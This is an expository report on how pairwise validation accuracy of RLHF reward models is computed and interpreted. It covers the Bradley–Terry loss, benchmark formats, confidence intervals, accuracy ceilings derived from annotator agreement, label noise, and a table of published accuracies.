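# Pairwise validation accuracy of reward models: healthy values, suspicious values and what the figure can show

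## What pairwise validation accuracy measures and why it is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgement because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. Before relying on a reward model, they usually test it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Pairwise validation accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (those not used in training) in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%.

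### From preference pairs to a policy

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method has three steps and starts from a language model that can already follow instructions.

First, labelers read a prompt and compare responses to it, two at a time in most datasets. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four responses and asked for the best one, since a labeler who has already read the prompt can judge more responses with little extra effort.

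Next, developers make the reward model by taking a copy of the language model, adding a small output layer that returns one number, and training the resulting model on the comparisons.

Last, they use its scores to improve the policy, the language model that will answer users. In policy gradient methods, the policy generates responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues did so partly to keep the policy's responses within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. Best-of-n sampling is simpler. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

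### Loss and accuracy

Fitting scores to comparisons requires an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair the loss is

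loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

and training minimises the average over the dataset. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives both forms, which are equivalent and both common in the literature. The difference r_chosen − r_rejected is the margin.

Accuracy comes from the same margins:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r_chosen > r_rejected) / (total number of pairs).

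Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size. The following invented example, in which two reward models score the same five pairs, shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Pair | Model A: chosen / rejected | Margin | Loss | Model B: chosen / rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 / 1.0 | +2.0 | 0.13 | 0.6 / 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.60 |
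| 2 | 0.5 / −1.0 | +1.5 | 0.20 | 0.1 / 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.0 / 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.31 | 0.7 / 0.4 | +0.3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | −0.5 / −1.0 | +0.5 | 0.47 | 0.3 / 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.0 / 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | −1.0 / 2.0 | −3.0 | 3.05 |
| Mean | | +0.90 | 0.42 | | −0.46 | 1.10 |

Both models order four of the five pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Model A clearly separates the responses in the first four pairs and is only slightly wrong on the fifth, while model B barely separates the first four and makes a large error on the fifth. Model B's loss is higher than log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

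The loss also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of model A's scores by ten leaves its accuracy at 80% but raises its mean loss from 0.42 to 1.00, because the margin on its one mistake is now ten times as large. This is why validation loss can climb late in a training run while validation accuracy stays flat, as the margins grow without changing the order of the responses. Accuracy could not replace the loss in training, because it changes only when a margin crosses zero and so gives the optimiser no gradient to follow.

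### Why accuracy became the usual check

A reward model's scores have no absolute scale. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3.2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses. Scales also differ between models in practice. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, compared the score distributions of several public reward models and found that few were bell-shaped and even fewer were centred on zero. To set a consistent scale, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model. Pairwise accuracy needs no such adjustment because it depends only on which response in each pair scores higher.

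Nobody can look up the right score for a response and measure a reward model's error directly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe RLHF in terms of a ground truth reward, which encodes what people want but is inaccessible to developers. They define accuracy as the probability that the reward model and the ground truth order a pair of responses the same way. With real data, labels have to stand in for the ground truth, and labelers often disagree, so measured accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with a particular set of labels.

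Those labels are comparisons because comparisons are more practical to collect than absolute scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. Some datasets also record how strongly the labeler preferred one response, but the usual conversion into chosen and rejected responses discards that information. It leaves only an ordering, and accuracy directly measures how often the reward model reproduces it.

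The test also takes little compute. Two thousand pairs require 4,000 scores and no text generation, whereas Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million generated responses. The compute needed for training limits how many reward models researchers can study that way. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried 113 reward models in best-of-n sampling, where the candidate responses need generating only once, but ran full policy gradient training with only 17. Pairwise accuracy is a useful substitute for training if it predicts how good the resulting policy will be, but Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies.

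### Training, held-out and benchmark accuracy

Three different figures go by the name of accuracy, and a report that omits which pairs it used leaves the reader guessing between them.

Training accuracy is the share of its training pairs that a model orders correctly. A large network can memorise these pairs, so a high value is weak evidence of anything. Lambert notes that most developers make only one pass through the data, called an epoch, to avoid such overfitting. During the first epoch, accuracy measured on each batch before the model is updated on it is close to a held-out measurement, because the model has not yet seen those pairs. This no longer holds from the second epoch on. The single-epoch practice has exceptions, including eight of the eighteen best models that Malik and colleagues list from their own training runs, which were trained for two epochs.

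Validation accuracy in the strict sense is accuracy on a held-out split, which consists of pairs from the same dataset that were not used for training. These pairs have prompts from the same source as the training pairs, labels from the same pool of labelers, and usually responses from the same language models. A good result means that what the reward model learned carries over to new pairs of that kind, but what it learned may include quirks specific to that dataset.

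An outside benchmark measures accuracy on pairs that other people built from other material. Lambert and colleagues created RewardBench, the first widely used outside benchmark, partly because new preference datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar had come out without test sets. Developers had been using the test sets of older datasets instead, which blurred the distinction between held-out and outside accuracy. In the RewardBench leaderboard's column for these older test sets, UltraRM-13b and PairRM have held-out accuracies because they trained on the same datasets' training splits. The Starling models did not, so their figures are outside accuracies and are not comparable with those of the other two models.

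*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on UltraFeedback after training them on UltraFeedback itself, HelpSteer3 or Anthropic's helpfulness data. It treats the test as in-distribution only for models trained on UltraFeedback.

All of these figures may come from data unlike the data the reward model scores during RLHF. Razin and colleagues point out that policy gradient training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and to responses from the current policy. If those differ much from the benchmark's prompts and responses, the benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

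### Ties and best-of-four benchmarks

Labelers may call two responses equally good, but a chosen–rejected format can't record a tie, so developers commonly drop such pairs. *DualEval* (2026), for instance, checks two reward models only on pairs with a decisive human winner. Dropping ties probably raises the accuracy, since people found the remaining pairs easier to separate.

The reward model may also give both responses the same score. This hardly ever happens with a continuous output, but it is common when a general language model rates each response on a short scale, such as 1 to 10. Under the formula above, a tie counts as an error. Suppose a language model ties on 30% of pairs and ranks 70% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 49%, which is below chance, but it would be 64% if each tie counted as half correct.

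Zhou and Li (2026) use the strict formula in *RMGAP*, a benchmark of responses in contrasting styles. They report an accuracy of 43.8% for a 7-billion-parameter chat model that rates responses one at a time, with 33.0% on writing tasks. They suggest that long, varied texts distract models of this type. Tied ratings could also lower the figure, and the accuracy alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

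Some newer benchmarks replace the pair with four responses, one correct and three wrong, and count a success only if the reward model scores the correct one highest. Random guessing then succeeds 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues chose this format for RewardBench 2 because the lower chance accuracy leaves more room between random guessing and the best models.

A pairwise score cannot be converted directly into a best-of-four score, or the reverse. If a model beats each wrong response with average probability p, its best-of-four score can lie anywhere between 3p − 2 (when its errors fall on different prompts) and p (when they all fall on the same prompts). At 70% pairwise accuracy, that range runs from 10% to 70%. Zhou and Li measured both for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the strongest models in their comparison, which scored 70.0% on pairs and 49.2% on sets of four. Chance is 25%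 on sets of four, so 49.2% is nearly twice the chance level, though the same score on pairs would be no better than guessing.

Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. By the same arithmetic, the change of format alone could reduce the score of a model with 90% pairwise accuracy to as low as 70%, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much harder the new prompts are.

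The headline score of RewardBench 2 depends partly on the size of the gaps between reward scores, though readers may take it for plain accuracy. It averages six domains, and one of them, Ties, consists of questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The Ties score depends partly on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right answers.

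### Sampling error

An accuracy figure is an estimate from a finite sample of pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the standard error, so at 70% accuracy the interval is about ±4 points with 500 pairs and ±2 points with 2,000.

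Benchmark subsets are often much smaller than that. The precise instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, and its best listed score, 66.3%, has an interval of about ±7 points. One subset of the original RewardBench has 46 pairs, so an accuracy of 70% has an interval of ±13 points. The formula is also doubtful at such sizes. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation behind it for samples below a few hundred, and an exact binomial interval is safer.

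The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but preference pairs often share a prompt. A labeler who picks the best of four responses produces three pairs with the same chosen response, so a reward model that underrates this response may get all three wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the simple ones. For a validation set of 2,000 pairs built from 500 prompts with four pairs each, the interval is ±2 points if the pairs are independent and ±4 points if the model always gets a prompt's four pairs all right or all wrong.

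When two reward models have scored the same pairs, Miller advises comparing them by the difference on each pair, because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. *DualEval* reports that its proprietary reward model beats a public one by 71.5% to 65.5% on 200 miscellaneous pairs, one of four domains in which the paper calls the proprietary model substantially closer to human preference. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the 6-point gap has an interval of ±9 points and could easily be chance. The paired interval would exclude zero only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 38 of the 200 pairs. The coding gap in the same comparison, 73.9% to 57.3% on 195 pairs, is large enough that the interval excludes zero with either calculation.

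Gaps too small to be statistically significant are common in language model evaluation generally. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for significance tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

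## How label disagreement limits the accuracy a reward model can reach

A larger validation set reduces sampling error but not disagreement between labelers. If 70% of labelers prefer one response in a pair and 30% prefer the other, a reward model that sees only the text can match a randomly chosen labeler at most 70% of the time. The average of this limit over a dataset is the accuracy ceiling, the highest expected accuracy any such model could reach against those labels. Developers rarely know how labelers would split on every pair, which they would need to calculate the ceiling exactly, but they can bound it using annotator agreement, the probability that two labelers independently judging the same pair choose the same response.

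### Deriving the ceiling from annotator agreement

For one pair, let p be the share of labelers who prefer the first response, and let q = |2p − 1|, which is 0 when labelers split evenly and 1 when they all agree.

Two labelers agree if both choose the first response or both choose the second, which has probability p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + q²)/2. The best available prediction is the response that most labelers prefer, and it matches a randomly chosen labeler's choice with probability (1 + q)/2. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same limit for emotion labels but writes it as an error rate, which is one minus the share of the most popular label.

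Averaging over all pairs gives the agreement a and the ceiling c:

a = (1 + mean of q²)/2

c = (1 + mean of q)/2

Since q lies between 0 and 1, q² is never larger than q, so c is at least a. The mean of q also cannot exceed the square root of the mean of q², which is √(2a − 1). Therefore

a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

These bounds are this report's own derivation, although the algebra matches a classical result from 1967 on nearest-neighbour classifiers. They hold under three assumptions:

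- Labelers judge independently, without seeing or discussing each other's choices.
- The labels behind the agreement figure and the labels in the validation set come from the same population of labelers.
- The reward model has no information about who labelled a pair. A model that could infer this might beat the ceiling, which makes annotator identity a possible form of leakage.

| Annotator agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
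|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The accuracy ceiling is lowest when labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. At 73% agreement, those groups would be 46% and 54% of the pairs. A perfect predictor is right on all of the first group and half of the second, which gives 73% accuracy. The ceiling is highest when labelers split in the same proportion on every pair. At 73% agreement, that split is 84 to 16, and a predictor that always picks the majority choice is right 84% of the time.

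The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and adding a third label per pair doesn't help, because the probability that three labelers are unanimous is (1 + 3q²)/4, which also depends only on q². A fourth label does help. At 73% agreement, four labelers would split two against two on about 20% of pairs in the coin-flip case and about 11% in the equal-doubt case. Most datasets have too few labels for this comparison, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected much denser ratings, describes about three annotators per item as typical.

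Averaging the majority's share on each pair overestimates the accuracy ceiling when each pair has few labels. If three labelers choose by coin toss, they are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is 75% even though the true ceiling is 50%. Inoshita found that corrections for this bias can give widely different results. On a dataset with seven emotion classes and an average of 3.4 annotators per text, the estimated ceiling ranged from 61% to 74% depending on the estimator.

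Another approach replaces repeated votes with soft labels, which give a probability for each item. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) averages the uncertainty in these labels to estimate the lowest possible error without training a classifier. The estimate depends on how accurate the probabilities are. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), the method produced an estimated minimum error higher than the test error of an existing image classifier. According to the paper, subjective labelers or biased language model annotators can cause similar failures.

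### Accuracy above annotator agreement

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree, though researchers often treat that rate as the ceiling. *UrbanAlign* (2026) predicts which of two street images people find safer or livelier. It randomly split the annotators into two groups and compared the groups' majority labels. The groups agreed on 81.6% of safety pairs and the model's accuracy was 81.8%, so the paper considers the category solved. By the formula above, 81.6% agreement allows a ceiling of up to about 90% against one group's labels, so the model may still have had considerable room to improve.

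A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two labelers agree with each other. When two labelers disagree, either of them may have departed from the majority's choice. A model that consistently predicts the majority's choice loses accuracy only when the labeler it is compared with departs from that choice.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 of their labels then predicted 100 new items, and the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times. They measured agreement partly with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators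 had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the classifier had 0.35 with the annotators. With evenly balanced labels, these values correspond to about 58% and 67% raw agreement. For annotators who agree 58% of the time, the formula allows a ceiling of up to 70%.

The two simulated annotators followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one person who labels everything twice. In further simulations, the classifier often beat annotator agreement even when the annotators had different thresholds, but this depended on the classifier having access to most of what influenced them. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems outperforming annotator agreement, across six papers.

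Measured accuracy can exceed the ceiling by chance in small samples, but only by a few points. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that when label certainty is near 60%, a score above 80% on at least 100 items has almost zero probability. Inoshita treats a significant excess over the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling estimate may be too low, that test labels may have leaked, or that the labels used for the ceiling may not match those used for the test.

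### How label noise hides quality

Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that a share e of validation labels point the wrong way. A reward model that is right on a share A of pairs gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated,

measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

| True accuracy | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
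|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 62% | 58% |

A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 74% when 20% of the labels are flipped. Two labelers with that error rate would agree with each other 68% of the time.

Label noise also shrinks the measured accuracy gap between two models to 1 − 2e times its true size, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6 points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many pairs as with clean labels. Developers could reverse the formula to recover the true accuracy, but the result is very sensitive to e. A measured 74% implies a true accuracy of 84% if the flip rate is 15%, and 98% if it is 25%.

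*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that many benchmarks have confused agreement with human labels and true accuracy.

Real labeling errors probably aren't spread evenly across pairs. The simulations in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) make errors more likely when two responses are similar in quality. They set the probability of a correct label to σ(βΔr), where Δr is the difference in quality and β is the labeler's reliability. Reward models are also likely to make more mistakes on such pairs, which changes their measured accuracy. Suppose half the pairs are clear and have perfect labels, while labelers get 40% of the close half wrong. If a model is right on every clear pair and on 80% of the close ones, its true accuracy is 90% and its measured accuracy is 78%. With the same number of label errors spread evenly, its measured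 accuracy would be 74%.

Even a small share of flipped validation labels lowers measured accuracy, but flipped training labels do much less damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped increasing shares of training labels and found that reward model accuracy held up until 30–40% were wrong. After random flips, most labels still favour the better response, so a model with enough data can still learn the right order. The model's confidence changed earlier, moving towards 50% as noise increased.

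### Measured agreement

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that labelers comparing Reddit summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data and 73% on the main evaluations. This puts the ceiling on reward model accuracy between 72% and 84%. The agreement rates exclude comparisons where someone expressed indifference, so agreement on all pairs was probably lower.

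Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one came from an early model and the other was written by a person. The corresponding ceilings on reward model accuracy are 65–77% and 80–89%. The same-policy comparisons are harder, and they are also closer to what a reward model does in RLHF, where it has to distinguish between responses from a single policy.

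More recently, *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, reports similar agreement between human annotators, nearly 80% on 300 samples. The ceiling would then be roughly 80–89%, though the agreement figure has a sampling error of about ±5 points.

Some studies report only kappa, which needs care to interpret. For two-way choices in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2a − 1, where a is the raw agreement rate, so 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46. When one category is much more common than the others, high raw agreement may largely reflect chance. Four AI judges in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, but 86% of answers received the same label. Judges who assigned that label at random to 86% of answers would agree at least 74% of the time.

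In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels for two datasets previously published with only combined labels. MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of its 12,000. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The weighted kappas were 0.268 and 0.389, but these can't be used in the ceiling formula because annotators could also choose ties and degrees of preference.

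### Random error and lasting differences of taste

A 70–30 split in labels can arise because 70% of people always prefer the first response and 30% always prefer the second, or because everyone is unsure and chooses the first response 70% of the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or administrative mistakes, and signal when it comes from labelers' beliefs and experience.

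The ceiling is 70% in both cases for a reward model that gives each response one score for everybody. Having the same people label the pair again would distinguish the two cases. People with fixed tastes would always repeat their choice, while people choosing at random with these odds would repeat it 58% of the time. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing agreement within and between annotators for this reason, but found in its review that language processing studies rarely report agreement within annotators. A model given the annotator's identity could in principle reach 100% if tastes are fixed, but would gain nothing from it if choices are purely random.

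Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement in their two datasets reflected taste or unclear requests. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Factual or other errors in the responses contributed in only 14% and 24%. The three researchers who assigned these categories also disagreed at times, with kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58 in a check on 50 pairs from each dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not ask annotators to repeat their labels, so the study can't show how stable each person's preferences were.

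Accuracy does not show whether a reward model can identify pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward margins identified these pairs, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models trained to predict a spread of rewards scored between 0.55 and 0.65, although all but one of them had about the same accuracy as the standard models.

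### What moves the ceiling

Developers can raise the ceiling without improving any reward model, because it depends on which pairs and labels they put in the validation set.

Majority labels help when individual labelers make independent errors. If labelers split 84 to 16 on every pair, the majority of three labelers chooses the more popular response 93% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 84% to 93%. If the dataset instead consists of pairs on which labelers always agree and pairs on which they split evenly, the ceiling stays at 73%, because majority voting doesn't make the labels on the evenly split pairs any more predictable.

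Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised labelers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If researchers judge as labelers do, agreement should rise to 78% when every comparison is equally doubtful, and should not rise at all when some comparisons are coin flips and the rest are unanimous. The observed 77% is closer to the first case, which suggests a ceiling near the top of the 72–83% range. This inference is rough, because researchers may differ from labelers and a few points of sampling error would change it considerably. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

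Dropping close pairs raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. In the coin-flip case, removing half of the evenly split pairs raises it from 73% to about 82%. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues selected reward models on a validation set restricted to confident labels. They set each labeler's confidence threshold so that the labels kept would agree with researchers 80% of the time on average. Such a set gives a cleaner comparison between models, but accuracy on it is less informative about the close pairs that are common in policy training. The same filtering did not help when training the reward models, because low-confidence labels were still useful, though less so than confident ones.

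Expert labelers raise the ceiling only if they agree with each other more than other labelers do. In one measurement by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which was no better than their 77% agreement with labelers. When researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%, but their judgements were no longer independent, so the ceiling formula does not apply.

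Labels from an AI judge can raise the accuracy ceiling to 100%, because a judge that always gives the same answer to the same pair has no random error. If that judge contradicts the human majority on 20% of pairs, a reward model that copies it perfectly scores 100% against the judge's labels but matches the human majority on only 80% of pairs. A reward model that always matches the human majority scores only 80% against the same labels.

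AI judges tend to be more consistent than people. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and human annotators nearly 80%. Some of that consistency may come from picking a winner even when people really disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge declared a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, about as often as on pairs where they agreed (73%). On HelpSteer2, it did so on 57% of the pairs with disagreement and 65% of those with agreement.

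Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, asked GPT-4o which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles. They then looked at pairs on which at least one principle favoured a response and no principles conflicted. Human labels contradicted this consensus on 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in a second safety dataset. GPT-4o's own overall preferences contradicted it less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also judged the principles, so this shows that it was consistent, not necessarily correct. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contradicted the consensus on 15.6% and 9.3% of pairs in the Anthropic data. The human labelers had not worked from these principles, so labels that contradict the consensus are not necessarily mistakes.

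Checking one model's labels against another's can reveal errors without showing which model made them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback often conflicted with the scores of an independent reward model, so at least one of the two is wrong on those pairs. Human involvement may help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelling under human guidance achieved higher agreement than either people or language models working alone.

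## Accuracies reported for published reward models and the range they suggest

Published reward models mostly score between 60% and 75% on ordinary human comparisons of open-ended responses, which is roughly the range annotator agreement would lead us to expect. Scores above 90% are common on pairs where one response is clearly correct or safe and the other is not. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of pairs it was measured on.

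### Reported figures

The early figures come from companies that hired their own labelers. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested reward models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, and *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) repeated the Reddit work on the same data. OpenAI moved from summaries to general instructions with its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two replies at each turn. That paper plots test accuracy as curves, but Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives figures for its own reward models on Anthropic's test sets and Meta's data.

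Newer figures tend to come from outside benchmarks. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested about twenty generative reward models on three benchmarks. These models write a judgement of two responses before picking one. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) built pairs in which only one response suits a particular user. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* announced scores on the original RewardBench for a 70-billion-parameter model.

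| Dataset | Source of labels | Held out | Model size | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, both from a supervised policy | Hired labelers | Pairs | 1.3B / 6.7B | 67.5% / 69.7% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries, both from an RLHF policy | Hired labelers | Pairs | 1.3B / 6.7B | 57.4% / 62.3% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| News summaries | Hired labelers | Whole dataset | 1.3B / 6.7B | 62.4% / 66.5% | Stiennon and colleagues |
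| Reddit summaries, replication | Hired labelers | Pairs | 1.3B | 64.8% | *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* |
| InstructGPT comparisons | About 40 contractors | A fifth of the labelers | 6B | 69.6% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| HHH evaluation | Researchers | Outside benchmark | 52B | 86% | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
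| Meta Helpfulness / Meta Safety | Hired annotators | 1,000 pairs per batch | Up to 70B | 63.2% / 64.5% | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic Helpful / Harmless | Crowdworkers | Test sets | Up to 70B | 72.0% / 74.7% | *Llama 2* |
| Arena prompts, four domains | People, ties dropped | Outside data | Undisclosed | 71.5–87.5% | *DualEval* |
| PPE-Preference | People | Outside benchmark | 4B to undisclosed | 60.4–69.8% | Lai and colleagues |
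| HelpSteer3 | People, several per pair | Test set | 4B to undisclosed | 72.5–79.9% | Lai and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | Mostly right against wrong answers | Outside benchmark | 4B to undisclosed | 82.7–93.4% | Lai and colleagues |
| RMGAP | Set by construction | Outside benchmark | 8B (best of 24 models) | 70.0% | Zhou and Li |
| Personalized RewardBench, three domains | Set by construction, checked by people | Outside benchmark | Undisclosed (best model) | 72.4–75.9% | Ma and colleagues |
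| LegalRewardBench | AI judge | Outside benchmark | 2B, untuned | 61.8% | *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* |
| RewardBench, safety / reasoning | Mostly set by construction | Outside benchmark | 70B | 95.1% / 98.1% | NVIDIA |

The dataset affects these figures more than the model does. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.4% on PPE-Preference, 72.8% on HelpSteer3 and 85.3% on RewardBench 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning enabled scored 68.7%, 79.9% and 93.1%. Claude scored about 7 to 8 points higher than the smaller model on each benchmark, but both models scored more than 24 points higher on RewardBench 2 than on PPE-Preference.

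### Why ordinary human comparisons give values in the 60s and 70s

Reward models fall short of 100% in large part because labelers disagree with each other. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the highest accuracy a reward model could reach between 73% and 84%. OpenAI's reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, so they had between 1 and 11 points left to gain.

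OpenAI tested its reward models on unfamiliar labelers by dividing its labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, in rotation. Accuracy on the group left out was 69.6%, about 3 points lower than on the groups used for training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* treats this as evidence that the reward models generalize, which is fair given the small drop. The drop also suggests that an ordinary random split, where the same people label both the training and the validation pairs, slightly overstates how well a reward model predicts other people's preferences.

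Close pairs lower the average further. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response, and *Llama 2* breaks accuracy down by that rating:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
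| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Meta's safety model has an accuracy of 94% on the most clearly different validation pairs and 55% on the closest. Its overall accuracy of 64.5% is well below the plain average of the four rating categories (72.9%) because most of the pairs are close. If a share s of the pairs were rated "better" or stronger, overall accuracy would be at least 76.3s + 55.3(1 − s). Since overall accuracy was 64.5%, s can be at most 44%, so at least 56% of the pairs were rated "slightly better" or closer. Without those pairs, Meta could have reported at least 76% for the same model. Meta argues that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for improving the policy.

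Anthropic discarded some close pairs, keeping only comparisons where the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. This may be one reason Meta's models scored about 9 points higher on Anthropic's helpfulness data than on Meta's own. Even so, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs when both summaries came from a supervised policy, and on 62.3% when both came from a policy trained with RLHF. Labelers' agreement with each other fell too, from 70.8% to 60.4%, though the second figure has a standard error of almost 6 points. Similarly, when Anthropic tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a cutoff, accuracy dropped as the cutoff rose. A team that keeps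 collecting comparisons from its latest policy may therefore see validation accuracy fall from batch to batch even as its reward model improves.

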